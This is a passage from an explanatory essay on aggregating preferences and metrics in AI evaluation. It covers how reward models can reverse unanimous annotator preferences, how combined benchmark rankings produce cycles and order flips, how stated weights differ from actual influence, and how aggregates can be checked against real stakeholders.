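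These constructions need more responses as the reward becomes more flexible, with a polynomial of degree 10 requiring 112 carefully placed ones. The theorems therefore show that no fixed degree or width gives a guarantee, but not that a large reward model makes such mistakes often. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, can fail in the same way.

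Changing the data works better. The example with one annotator went wrong because some comparisons involved much larger differences in features than others. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if these differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, provided that at least two voters have different preferences. With such data, turning the reward's weights towards a voter's own always lowers that voter's loss. If the reward didn't match a preference that all the voters shared, the developer could turn the weights in a way that lowered everyone's loss, so the reward wouldn't have been the best fit.

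Both conditions matter, since the reward can still reverse a unanimous preference if the directions are uniform but the lengths vary. The developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling every difference before calculating the loss. In the example with one annotator, this is just enough to put c back above b. Balancing the directions is harder and may require new comparisons.

Even with perfectly balanced data, the reward can violate pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If 51% of votes support one set of weights and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to adopt the first set completely, then switch to the second if a few votes change. A developer might reasonably prefer weights between the two.

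Ge and colleagues instead replace the loss with a voting rule. They prove that a linear rule can't satisfy Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair. Their solution scores each response by the number of rivals it beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring response that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they didn't set out to outperform existing training methods.

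Their rule also assumes that each annotator's ranking could come from a linear reward. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption. They point out that a linear reward can produce only a small share of the possible rankings when there are many more responses than features. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order but cannot put the middle one first.

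Their method gives each response c an individual adjustment, called slack:

reward of c = weighted sum of c's features + slack of c

In the example with three responses, a slack of just over 1 for the middle one ranks it first. The method finds the weights and adjustments that respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, using the least total slack. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but keeps every unanimous preference. The total slack measures how far the reward must depart from a linear one to satisfy the axioms.

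A new response has no slack, so the developer can score it only with the weighted sum. Minimising the slack doesn't ensure that the weighted sum ranks responses well on its own. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the weighted sum gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. A larger penalty generally leads to fewer mistakes but more slack.

The test data came from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions and 768 features per statement. The table shows how often the weighted sum alone reversed the preferences that the method is designed to preserve.

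| Preferences reversed | Linear Bradley–Terry reward | Slack method with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Overall, the method removed about 92% of the violations. Nasipuri and colleagues report this as a 16.12% reduction, but it is a fall of 16.12 percentage points. Most of these violations were of majority preferences. Reversals of unanimous preferences are more worrying, and the ordinary reward reversed about one in 45 unanimous pairs, so the problem isn't confined to artificial examples.

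However, they scored both rewards on the same preferences they had used for fitting. The slack method directly penalises reversals of those preferences, so it should do well on this test. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs of statements per trial, it could also easily fit them closely. The results don't show which reward would better rank new statements.

Reducing majority violations also doesn't necessarily make people better off. In the earlier example, 60% of users slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B. When β was 5, the Bradley–Terry reward ranked B first, against the majority's preference, though B gave users nearly twice the average utility of A. A reward that satisfied pairwise majority consistency would have to rank A first.

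### People who were never annotators

Both axioms refer only to the annotators' preferences, so a reward can satisfy them regardless of how it treats anyone else.

Suppose the developer in the same example recruits annotators only from the 60% of users who slightly prefer A. All the annotators now agree, so Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency both require the reward to rank A first. A is also the best choice for the annotators, who get an average utility of 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B. Across all users, however, the averages are still 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, so the reward favours an option that gives users only about half the average utility of B.

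Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts students who need the grant to afford college.

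If some annotators have low incomes and the company records this, it can give their answers more weight or test the reward separately for them. If no annotators have low incomes, reweighting the comparisons cannot recover low-income people's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy extend Pareto optimality to pairs of responses that nobody has compared, which is valuable because a chatbot constantly produces new text. But this extension still starts from the existing annotators' preferences, and a low-income student's preferences may be quite different.

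A list of principles used as voters can leave out something people value, such as privacy, just as a leaderboard's tests can. Majority voting among principles also ignores the size of each difference. Suppose one response is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest than another, but far more harmful. It wins by two principles to one, although many of the people affected might think the harm matters more. The developer would have to ask them how much extra help would make up for the harm.

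## Benchmark scores that combine several metrics

It is even harder to tell what stakeholders value from AI benchmarks, because the evaluators are usually metrics and nobody asks the stakeholders. A speed metric can rank every model, but it doesn't show how many more wrong answers stakeholders would accept for a faster reply.

Gordienko and colleagues studied such rankings on HELM MMLU, which records how 23 language models performed on MMLU's 57 subjects and is the source of the Human Aging example. They looked for cycles and for cases where adding a model changed the order of the existing ones.

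### Cycles and order flips

The subject Formal Logic provides a cycle among three models:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) |
| Length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Comparing each pair by which model wins on most metrics therefore gives no ranking, because every model loses to one of the others.

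Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every set of three metrics from a list of six, which also included the number of output tokens and two measures based on the probabilities a model assigns to text. With 22 models, that gives about 30,000 combinations of three metrics and three models per subject. A single cycle was enough for a subject to count, so the figure of 51 doesn't show how common cycles are within a subject.

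The Borda count avoids cycles, but adding a model can change how it orders the others. For each subject, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the addition reversed the order of at least two of the original 15.

In High School World History, for example, Claude 3 Opus was third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2 dropped it to fifth, behind both. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. It therefore lowered Claude's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's, which reversed their overall order even though someone choosing between them had no new information about either.

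### A test for coherent rankings

Gordienko and colleagues don't conclude that combining metrics is hopeless. They propose a procedure for finding out when pairwise majority will work:

1. Turn each metric's scores on each task into a ranking of the models.
2. Check whether the rankings meet one of three conditions that guarantee a coherent majority ranking. One is single-peakedness. Another, group separability, requires that any set of models can be split so that each metric puts one part entirely above or entirely below the other. Both guarantees need an odd number of metrics. The third condition is that no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.
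3. If no condition holds, check the majority results directly, and report the ranking if they form one.
4. If they don't, look for a model that beats every other model.
5. If there is none, take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Choose from this shortlist by the application's priorities, such as accuracy.

They also recommend checking whether the result holds when the data changes slightly. When they resampled the test questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

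The later steps are useful when the full ranking fails. The researchers compared seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time, using OpenML, a suite of 80 datasets. Only four datasets met a condition in step 2, but 40 had a coherent majority ranking. Another 21 had one classifier that beat all the others, and for 18 of the remaining 19, the steps ruled out at least one classifier.

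The researchers think a single overall ranking is justified when the metrics' rankings fit together well enough. They point out that a coherent majority ranking has the fewest possible pairwise disagreements with the metrics' rankings. This is a good defence of the ranking as a summary of the metrics, but if three metrics are nearly identical, each disagreement with them counts three times.

### Coherence from repeated metrics

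The main experiment used six metrics. Four measured accuracy and differed only in how much extra text or formatting variation they allowed in a correct answer. The other two measured time and length. Gordienko and colleagues tried all 42 combinations of three or more metrics on 83 sets of models, which gave 198,702 profiles across the 57 subjects. Pairwise majority was transitive in 93.65% of the profiles, compared with 66.64% when each metric ranked the models at random.

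This evidence that real metrics combine coherently is weaker than it looks. Of the 83 model sets, 78 contained only three to five models, and coherence becomes rarer as the number of models grows. With three metrics, the majority was transitive in 98.3% of profiles for three models but only 80.0% for nine. The accuracy metrics also outnumbered the efficiency metrics in 32 of the 42 metric sets and were outnumbered in only four.

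The table shows how much this matters for sets of three metrics.

| Metrics | Transitive majority | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100% | 99.98% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 99.94% | 82.39% |
| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 80.84% | 39.79% |
| Three random rankings | 80–83% | 46.13% |

If two of three metrics give the same ranking, the majority ranking matches it regardless of the third metric. The rates near 100% therefore result mostly from counting accuracy more than once.

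The range in the bottom row comes from averaging the chance rates over the sizes of the 83 model sets. Three random rankings give a transitive majority 94% of the time with three models, 83% with four, 68% with five and 14% with nine. The rates for the few sets of six or seven models must fall between the last two. When accuracy has only one vote, the majority is about as likely to be transitive as it would be by chance, and single-peakedness is less common than it would be by chance. These sets of three metrics are more coherent than random rankings only when accuracy has at least two votes.

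The Formal Logic cycle shows how repetition creates coherence. Suppose a developer adds two more metrics that rank the three models as accuracy does. The votes are now:

- GPT-4 over Qwen1.5, by four to one.
- Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5, by four to one.
- GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, by three to two.

The cycle has disappeared, and the result is the accuracy ranking. Time and length no longer affect the result, which would be the same for all 36 combinations of their possible rankings of the three models, excluding ties. Before the additions, any of the six possible rankings could have been the result if time and length had both produced it.

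The procedure's result has changed, although the developer has learned nothing new about the models. With three metrics, the shortlist contains all three models. With five, the rankings still fail every condition in step 2, because repeating a ranking doesn't remove the conflict with the others. But step 3 now requires the developer to report the accuracy ranking.

Repeating a metric on purpose, as in the Human Aging example, is reasonable if the developer can explain why accuracy matters more. But accuracy can also get extra weight by accident, when a benchmark reports four versions of it and someone gives each version a vote.

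### When agreement is evidence

Gordienko and colleagues hold that the accuracy metrics agree because they all measure the same thing, and they find that their three conditions hold more often when metrics agree more. If several imperfect measures of one ability give the same ranking, that could be good evidence that the ranking is right.

Agreement among metrics is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. The four accuracy metrics score the same answers to the same questions, so a flaw in the questions affects all of them. Their agreement shows that formatting rules make little difference, but it is weak evidence that the models' ranking reflects skill in formal logic. New questions or independent human graders would test this better.

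PMLB, another suite in the study, supports the reply better. Its three metrics are accuracy, robustness to changes in the input data, and robustness to wrong labels. These measure related aspects of a classifier's reliability, but they require separate tests and sometimes rank classifiers differently. The majority ranking of six classifiers was transitive on 51 of 63 datasets (81%). With random rankings, it would be transitive less than 68% of the time, which is the rate for five classifiers. Here the coherence suggests that the metrics have something in common.

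The reply therefore succeeds when the metrics could have disagreed and the ranking claims to measure only what they share. It can't justify giving that shared quality more weight than others. Even if all four metrics measured accuracy perfectly, a user who also cared about speed would have no reason to give accuracy four votes and speed one. The developer could first combine the accuracy metrics into a single score, but would then have to decide how to weigh accuracy against speed.

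### Stated weights and actual influence

Averaging scores doesn't avoid this problem, even when a developer states the weights. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) studied composite indicators, which combine several measurements into one score for a country, university or other unit. They defined a measurement's influence as how much the composite's variance would fall, on average, if that measurement were fixed.

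Suppose a composite averages two uncorrelated indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². The influence of indicator 1 is

w₁²σ₁² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²)

With equal weights, the indicator that varies more has more influence. Imagine four AI models with these scores for coding and honesty:

| Model | Coding | Honesty | Equal weights | Weights of 1/6 and 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 73 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
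| B | 60 | 81 | 70.5 | 77.5 |
| C | 40 | 69 | 54.5 | 64.2 |
| D | 20 | 77 | 48.5 | 67.5 |

The variance is 500 for coding and 20 for honesty. With equal weights, coding therefore has about 96% of the influence and honesty 4%, and the overall ranking matches the coding ranking. Giving honesty five times the weight of coding equalises their influence, and the order becomes B, A, D, C.

The new weights may still be wrong. The ratio of two weights determines how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in the other. Under equal weights, a one-point gain in honesty makes up for a one-point loss in coding, while under the new weights it makes up for a five-point loss. If users would accept the one-for-one trade, the original ranking is right for them, and honesty has little influence on it because the models are similarly honest. It would still be wrong to tell them that honesty accounts for half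 of the ranking.

Correlation between metrics also changes how much each one influences the combined score. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, after rescaling them to have equal variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both, teaching and administration each have about 66% influence and publications have 23%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the metrics overlap.) Two metrics that partly repeat each other therefore gain influence in an average, as they do in a vote.

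The effects were large in real indices. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence. The 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of countries' development, gave its four indicators weights of between 11% and 33%, but they were so strongly correlated that all four had roughly equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

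Changing the weights can't always solve this. For five indices, the researchers calculated which weights would make the indicators' relative influence match their stated importance. In four of them, at least one indicator needed a negative weight, so a better score on it would lower the total.

### How a current index sets its weights

The Intelligence Index is a widely used composite score for AI models, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%. Version 4.3, from September 2026, weighted agents at 30%, coding at 20%, general at 30% and scientific reasoning at 20%.

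Artificial Analysis says its methodology emphasises "fairness and real-world applicability". When it announced version 4.3, it said the recent changes brought the index closer to real-world problem solving, added private test sets to prevent gaming, and left more room for models to improve. These are good reasons to replace tests that are easy, public or artificial, but they don't determine whether coding should have a weight of 20% or 25%, because that depends on what users need.

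The choice of weights can change a model's score. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, with a total of 26.0. If an office gives knowledge work a weight of 40% and science 10%, and leaves the other two at 25%, the total rises to 30.2. If a laboratory instead gives science 40% and knowledge work 10%, the total falls to 21.9. Each set of weights would produce a coherent ranking of all the models.

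Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases each capability's weight on how often it appears in real-world tasks in the field, using categories of work like those in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For example, the index for finance and accounting gives a weight of 30% to planning and carrying out multi-step tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

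Weighting tasks by how often people do them connects the weights to something outside the benchmark, which is an improvement, but a task's frequency can differ from its value. An accountant may format spreadsheets every day and detect fraud once a year, yet care far more that an assistant gets the fraud case right.

### Diversity against stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) found a link between repetition and consistency. They treated each task in a benchmark as a voter and measured how much the tasks' rankings disagreed. Their diversity score is 0 if all the rankings are the same and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

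They then looked for the largest change in the overall ranking that an apparently irrelevant change could cause. For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score on the task changes from s to

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score for random answers and is the same for every model. The models keep their order on the task, but the gaps between them shrink to α times their former size. When the benchmark averages the tasks, this has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by α. The test therefore shows how much a ranking depends on its weights.

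More diverse benchmarks were less stable. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst combination of changes reversed the order of 12% of its model pairs. OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst combination reversed 54%. Across the averaging benchmarks, diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.96.

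These are worst cases, and the search could randomise 99% or more of the answers on some tasks. But even when it left at least half the answers on every task intact, it reversed up to 13% of the pairs in OpenLLM's ranking.

For benchmarks that rank models by win rate, Zhang and Hardt instead took the top 20% of models and added others from the remaining 80%. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by half the length of the shortened list or more. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was weaker here, at 0.61, perhaps partly because the researchers had to estimate many missing scores.

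The most stable benchmark in the study was an artificial one that copied a single task 100 times. It was perfectly stable even though the task's scores were random numbers, so stability isn't evidence that a benchmark measures anything. The most diverse benchmark used different random numbers for each task, so diversity isn't evidence of value either.

A developer who judged a benchmark by its stability would have a reason to remove any test whose rankings differed from the rest. If that test measured privacy, removing it would make the benchmark's overall ranking more stable but less useful to people who care about privacy. Removing the test would be justified if its scores were mostly noise, but a difference in rankings doesn't show that they are.

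### Choosing metrics to represent the others

Developers often want a version of a large benchmark that costs less to run. BIG-bench Lite, for instance, uses 24 of BIG-bench's more than 200 tasks. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two definitions of what it means for such a subset to represent the full set of metrics.

Positional representation ensures that a model ranked highly by many of the original metrics is also ranked highly by some of the chosen ones. The developer sets a group size g. For every r, if at least ℓ × g of the original metrics rank a model in the top r places, at least ℓ of the chosen metrics must do so too. For example, if g is 10 and 23 of 100 original metrics rank a model first, at least two of the chosen metrics must also rank it first.

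A simple procedure finds a suitable subset of the metrics. It goes down the rankings from the top and records a claim each time a model has appeared another g times. It then repeatedly adds the metric that satisfies the most remaining claims. With n metrics and m models, it selects at most roughly (n/g) × log m metrics.

Positional proportionality also limits how much support a model can gain. The share of chosen metrics that put a model in the top r places must be within ε of the share in the full set. If 20 of 100 metrics rank a model first and ε is 0.04, between 16% and 24% of the chosen metrics must rank it first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that such a subset closely preserves the results of the Borda count and similar rules.

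Both definitions help save money without distorting a benchmark, but they also preserve any imbalance in the full benchmark. Suppose 80 of 100 metrics measure accuracy and rank model A first, while the other 20 measure privacy and rank model B first. With ε at 0.04, A must come first on 76–84% of the chosen metrics. Adding 100 more versions of the accuracy metric raises this range to 86–94%, even though no one cares less about privacy than before.

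Procaccia and colleagues note that their setting has no voters, and they don't claim to represent people. They extend both definitions so that a developer can specify groups of metrics that the subset must represent. This could protect the privacy metrics, but the developer would still need to know how much privacy matters to the people who will use the model.

A rule that represents metrics would also represent people if each metric stood for the same number of people and ranked the models as those people would. But most people care about several metrics and will trade one for another. In the Formal Logic example, GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5 and 0.08 seconds slower. Suppose nobody cares about a fraction of a byte, and nobody would give up more than two points of accuracy to save a hundredth of a second. Saving 0.08 seconds is then worth at most 16 points of accuracy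 to any user, so every user prefers GPT-4.

All the users prefer GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 beats it on two of the three metrics, so pairwise majority ranks GPT-3.5 higher. The rule contradicts the users' unanimous preference even though it satisfies Pareto optimality for the metrics. A subset that represented the three metrics perfectly would lead to the same mistake.

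## Checking an aggregate against its stakeholders

In the Formal Logic example, pairwise majority reversed a preference that every user shared, and nobody could have discovered this from the metrics alone, without asking the users. Evaluators can collect evidence from outside an aggregate in several ways, such as predicting individual people's verdicts or asking people whether they accept the rule. Any of these checks can expose a coherent, repeatable aggregate that serves people badly, but a bad aggregate can also pass any one of them.

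### Predicting each person's verdicts

The most direct test compares the aggregate with people's verdicts on cases that nobody used to build it:

1. Recruit people from every group that the result should serve.
2. Show each person pairs of new options and record which option they think is better.
3. Count how often the aggregate ranks the same option higher.
4. Report this match rate separately for each group.

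The last step matters because a high pooled match rate can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose an aggregate matches 90% of people 85% of the time and the other 10% only 35% of the time. The pooled match rate is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%, even though the aggregate does worse than a coin toss for the smaller group. Reversing its verdicts would raise that group's match rate to 65%.

The maximum match rate depends on how much people disagree and how often they change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports data on both. In one of its two studies, 82 people chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers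 chose three pairs on which they expected almost everyone to agree and three on which they expected people to disagree. The table averages the results for each set of three.

| | Uncontroversial pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that favour the more popular patient | 99.5% | 62.7% |
| Answers that match the person's own usual choice | 99.3% | 86.7% |

An aggregate gives everyone the same verdict, so on the controversial pairs it could match at most about 63% of answers, by always siding with the majority. Someone who knew each person's usual choice could match 87%. The difference of 24 percentage points comes from using one verdict for everybody, and the remaining 13 points come from people changing their answers.

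The match rate also depends on which cases are tested. The best possible rate is over 99% on the uncontroversial pairs and 81% on an even mixture of controversial and uncontroversial pairs, so a developer can raise the rate by adding more uncontroversial ones, without improving the aggregate. Reporting the controversial pairs separately prevents this.

Reporting by group doesn't help a group that nobody thought to define. A developer can partly solve this by publishing how match rates vary across individuals, since a cluster of people near 35% would be visible even if nobody knew what they had in common. A small group's match rate can also be imprecise if there is too little data. With 100 independent answers, a match rate of 35% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the margin is wider if a few people supplied most of the answers.

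Finally, a match rate doesn't measure how much people care, so it favours an option that most people slightly prefer over one that a minority strongly prefers. A developer who claims to deliver the highest average benefit therefore needs to ask people which option they prefer and by how much.

### Counting violations of an axiom

Modern AI systems are too complex and random for anyone to prove that they always satisfy an axiom, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system violates one.

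One of the axioms, participation, requires that stating your preferences never gets you an outcome you like less. A developer can test this by giving the system the same request with and without one stakeholder's stated preferences, checking which output that stakeholder prefers, and repeating the comparison with other stakeholders and requests.

Their example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. Its ten stakeholders are the education authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions that each want prominence in the answers. Suppose a developer tests 200 requests for each stakeholder, which gives 2,000 comparisons, and finds 60 violations. The overall rate is only 3%, but if all 60 involve the same small college, stating its preferences harms that college in 30% of its comparisons.

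Pareto optimality is harder to test, because nobody can compare an output with every other output the system could have produced. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing the output with a sample of alternatives, or with what the system produces when it receives no preferences. If every stakeholder prefers the output produced without preferences, collecting their preferences has made the result worse for all of them.

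Bachmann and colleagues report no measurements of their own. Nasipuri and colleagues count reversals of unanimous preferences, a kind of fault that checking an aggregate against its stakeholders can find.

A low count of violations is weaker evidence than a high one. With randomness off, a system that ignores stakeholders gives the same output with and without their preferences, so it never violates participation or does worse than its own output without preferences. The developer therefore has to check that the output changes when preferences do. With randomness on, the same system could seem to violate participation often, because two runs differ by chance. Running it twice on identical input would show how many apparent violations to expect from chance alone.

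The count also requires knowing which of two outputs each stakeholder prefers. Stakeholders can't read thousands of outputs, so Bachmann and colleagues expect developers to infer most of these preferences with tools such as reward models, which can make mistakes. They also warn that the results would depend heavily on the choice of test cases.

Going against a majority may be right if the minority has far more at stake, so not every violation is a fault. Repeated losses for the same stakeholders are more worrying. Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking for this over a long series of requests, for example by looking for a university that offers suitable courses but never appears in the answers.

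### Predicting an outside outcome

A developer can also check whether a score predicts something people do. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, tried this with a score for 50 AI agents, including coding assistants and web-browsing agents. The score combines benchmark results (weighted 35%), adoption (25%), the tone of online discussion (20%), and the health of the project behind the agent (20%). Gao and colleagues describe these weights as a reasoned starting point, not a measured result.

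The full score includes download and installation counts, so it would predict adoption partly because it already measures it. Gao and colleagues therefore tested only the part based on benchmarks and online tone. For the 35 agents with public GitHub repositories, they measured how closely the agents' ranking on this partial score matched their rankings on three signs of adoption.

| Sign of adoption | Rank correlation with the partial score |
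|---|---|
| GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow | 0.52 |
| Number of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow | 0.49 |
| Installations in the code editor VS Code | 0.44 |

A rank correlation of 0.52 typically means that the score puts about two-thirds of pairs of agents in the right order, compared with half by chance. With only 35 agents, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.7. The result for installations is weaker than it looks because 24 of the 35 agents had none. Gao and colleagues point out that this result mainly reflects whether the score separates agents available in VS Code from the others.

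This is still better evidence than a score's agreement with its own inputs. Benchmarks alone had a correlation of 0.40 with GitHub stars, and online tone alone had 0.31, so the combination may predict adoption better than either part. The score and the adoption measures aren't fully separate, since some of the posts behind the tone score came from Stack Overflow and GitHub, but tone differs from the number of questions or stars.

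The test doesn't validate the full score, because all three signs of adoption are among the 18 signals that Gao and colleagues list for the full framework. They recommend testing the full score against something independent of all 18, such as a survey of developers' preferences.

How a developer measures adoption also affects the full score. Among the 11 agents with published results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, OpenAI Codex came second on that test but fourth on the full score. It had no public repository, package or extension at the time, so its adoption score was zero. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their data, not to the agent's quality.

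Even perfect adoption data would not fully measure value. People may use a tool because it is free, famous, or their employer's choice. They may also ask more questions about a tool because it is confusing, so a worse design could raise one of the three signs. In this study, agents with more adoption tended to attract more negative discussion, with a correlation of −0.29. Adoption data also leaves out people affected by a tool they didn't choose, such as customers whose data passes through software that a coding agent wrote.

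A stronger test would use an outcome closer to the stakeholders' aims. For a coding agent, this might be the hours of work it saves, minus the time developers spend correcting its mistakes, along with the number of faults that reach customers.

### Learning the rule from overall verdicts

The tests so far take the aggregation rule as given. Another approach is to ask people to rate both the parts and the whole, then work out how they combine the parts. Kitch and Shah (2026) developed a method for this in *Learning What Evaluators Value* and applied it to hotel guests, who rate things like location and cleanliness as well as their whole stay, and to academic reviewers.

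Researchers usually assume that an overall verdict is a weighted sum of the separate scores, but this can misrepresent what people want. Suppose people approve of an AI response if it is both accurate and safe and reject it otherwise, so the two qualities matter equally to them. A developer collects verdicts on 10 responses that are both, 40 that are accurate but unsafe, and 10 that are safe but inaccurate. The weighted sum that best fits these verdicts gives accuracy a weight of 0.11 and safety a weight of 0.44. Safety seems four times as important only because the sample contains four times as many accurate but unsafe responses as safe but inaccurate ones.

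Kitch and Shah assume only that raising one score, with the others unchanged, never lowers the overall verdict. Their method looks for a function f that satisfies this condition, together with a weighted sum g (plus a constant), and makes the following total as small as possible:

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²

Here x is a list of separate scores and y is the overall verdict that came with it. A large λ keeps f close to a weighted sum, while a λ of zero lets f take any shape that satisfies the condition. The method tries several values of λ and keeps the one whose f best predicts verdicts that weren't used to fit it.

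On 332,349 hotel reviews from 2019, the method predicted overall ratings with about 12% less error than a weighted sum. Much of the remaining error comes from guests who gave the same separate scores but different overall ratings, a difference that no rule based on those scores could predict. After Kitch and Shah subtracted their estimate of this unavoidable error, the method's error was 69% lower than the weighted sum's.

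The method also gave a clear result on 75,859 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Reviewers scored each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4, and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the paper's other scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. No weighted sum can reproduce this pattern, because in a weighted sum an extra point on a criterion adds the same amount whatever the other scores are. A conference that averaged the three scores would rank papers coherently, but not by its own reviewers' standards.

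This approach also separates a judge's consistency from its agreement with people. Kitch and Shah compared human reviews from the 2024 conference with reviews of the same papers by two AI models of that period.

| Reviewer | Variation in overall ratings for the same separate scores | Average squared gap from the human rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 5.157 |
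| Humans | 1.251 | (not applicable) |

Llama combined its scores slightly more consistently than the human reviewers did as a group, but its rule typically gave a rating more than two points away from theirs.

The learned rule reflects the preferences of the people who supplied the verdicts. Conference reviewers, for example, may reward novelty more than the engineers who will use the research would. The rule also leaves out any quality that nobody rated. It averages over groups unless a developer fits it separately for each one, as Kitch and Shah did for business travellers, couples and families. Even their mild assumption that more of a quality never makes the result worse can fail, since making an answer longer may improve it only up to a point and then make it worse.

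Kitch and Shah suggest using the learned rule to identify reviewers who combine scores in unusual ways. Under a simplified model of how the conference accepts papers, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if everyone used the common rule. Decisions would then depend less on which reviewers a paper happened to get. But a reviewer who departs from the common rule may have good reasons, so it is safer to use the rule to prompt a second look, as they propose, than to correct ratings automatically.

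### Agreement with simulated people

Collecting human verdicts is expensive, so some researchers simulate them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a rule to combine scores from ten AI judges, each scoring answers on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. The rule learned to predict overall scores from 14 "personas", which were language models instructed to rate answers as people such as a child, a professor or a chief executive would.

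The best learned rule explained 58% of the variation in the personas' scores on 2,000 answers, a fifth of which were held back for testing. The mean of the ten judges' scores explained 50%, and the best single judge explained 35%.

Sprejer and colleagues write that their analysis reveals "which evaluation dimensions humans value most", but no human had scored any of the answers. They acknowledge elsewhere that the simulated scores may miss real preferences, and that using language models to check other language models is somewhat circular.

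The problem is that agreement doesn't carry over from simulated people to real ones. Explaining 58% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 between the rule and the personas. Suppose the personas' scores had a correlation of 0.7 with real people's scores, which would be quite good. The correlation r between the rule and real people could then be anything in this range:

0.76 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.7²))

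This runs from about 0.07 to nearly 1, so the rule could be almost useless for predicting real people or almost perfect, depending on whether it captures the part of the personas' scores that real people share. Judges and personas may also share tastes that people lack, such as a preference for long answers, because AI judges often make correlated errors.

In the study's robustness tests, the learned rules adjusted when the researchers distorted the judges' scores, and remained fairly accurate. But when the researchers distorted the personas' scores, the rules learned the distortion, because they were trained to match those scores and had no way to correct them. When half the personas avoided very high and very low scores, the rules explained less than 40% of the variation.

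The finding that harmlessness contributed little needs similar care. Sprejer and colleagues measured a judge's importance by how statistically certain its effect was, not how large. If nearly all the answers were harmless, harmlessness could also contribute little here even though it matters greatly to people.

Before paying anyone, a developer can use simulated people to check that a method recovers known preferences and to find out which kinds of people it predicts badly. In this study, a rule trained separately for each persona explained 69% of the variation in the simulated student's scores but only 44% in the simulated child's. Learning anything about real students or children would require collecting their scores for some of the same answers, as Sprejer and colleagues recommend for future work.

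### Asking people whether they endorse the rule

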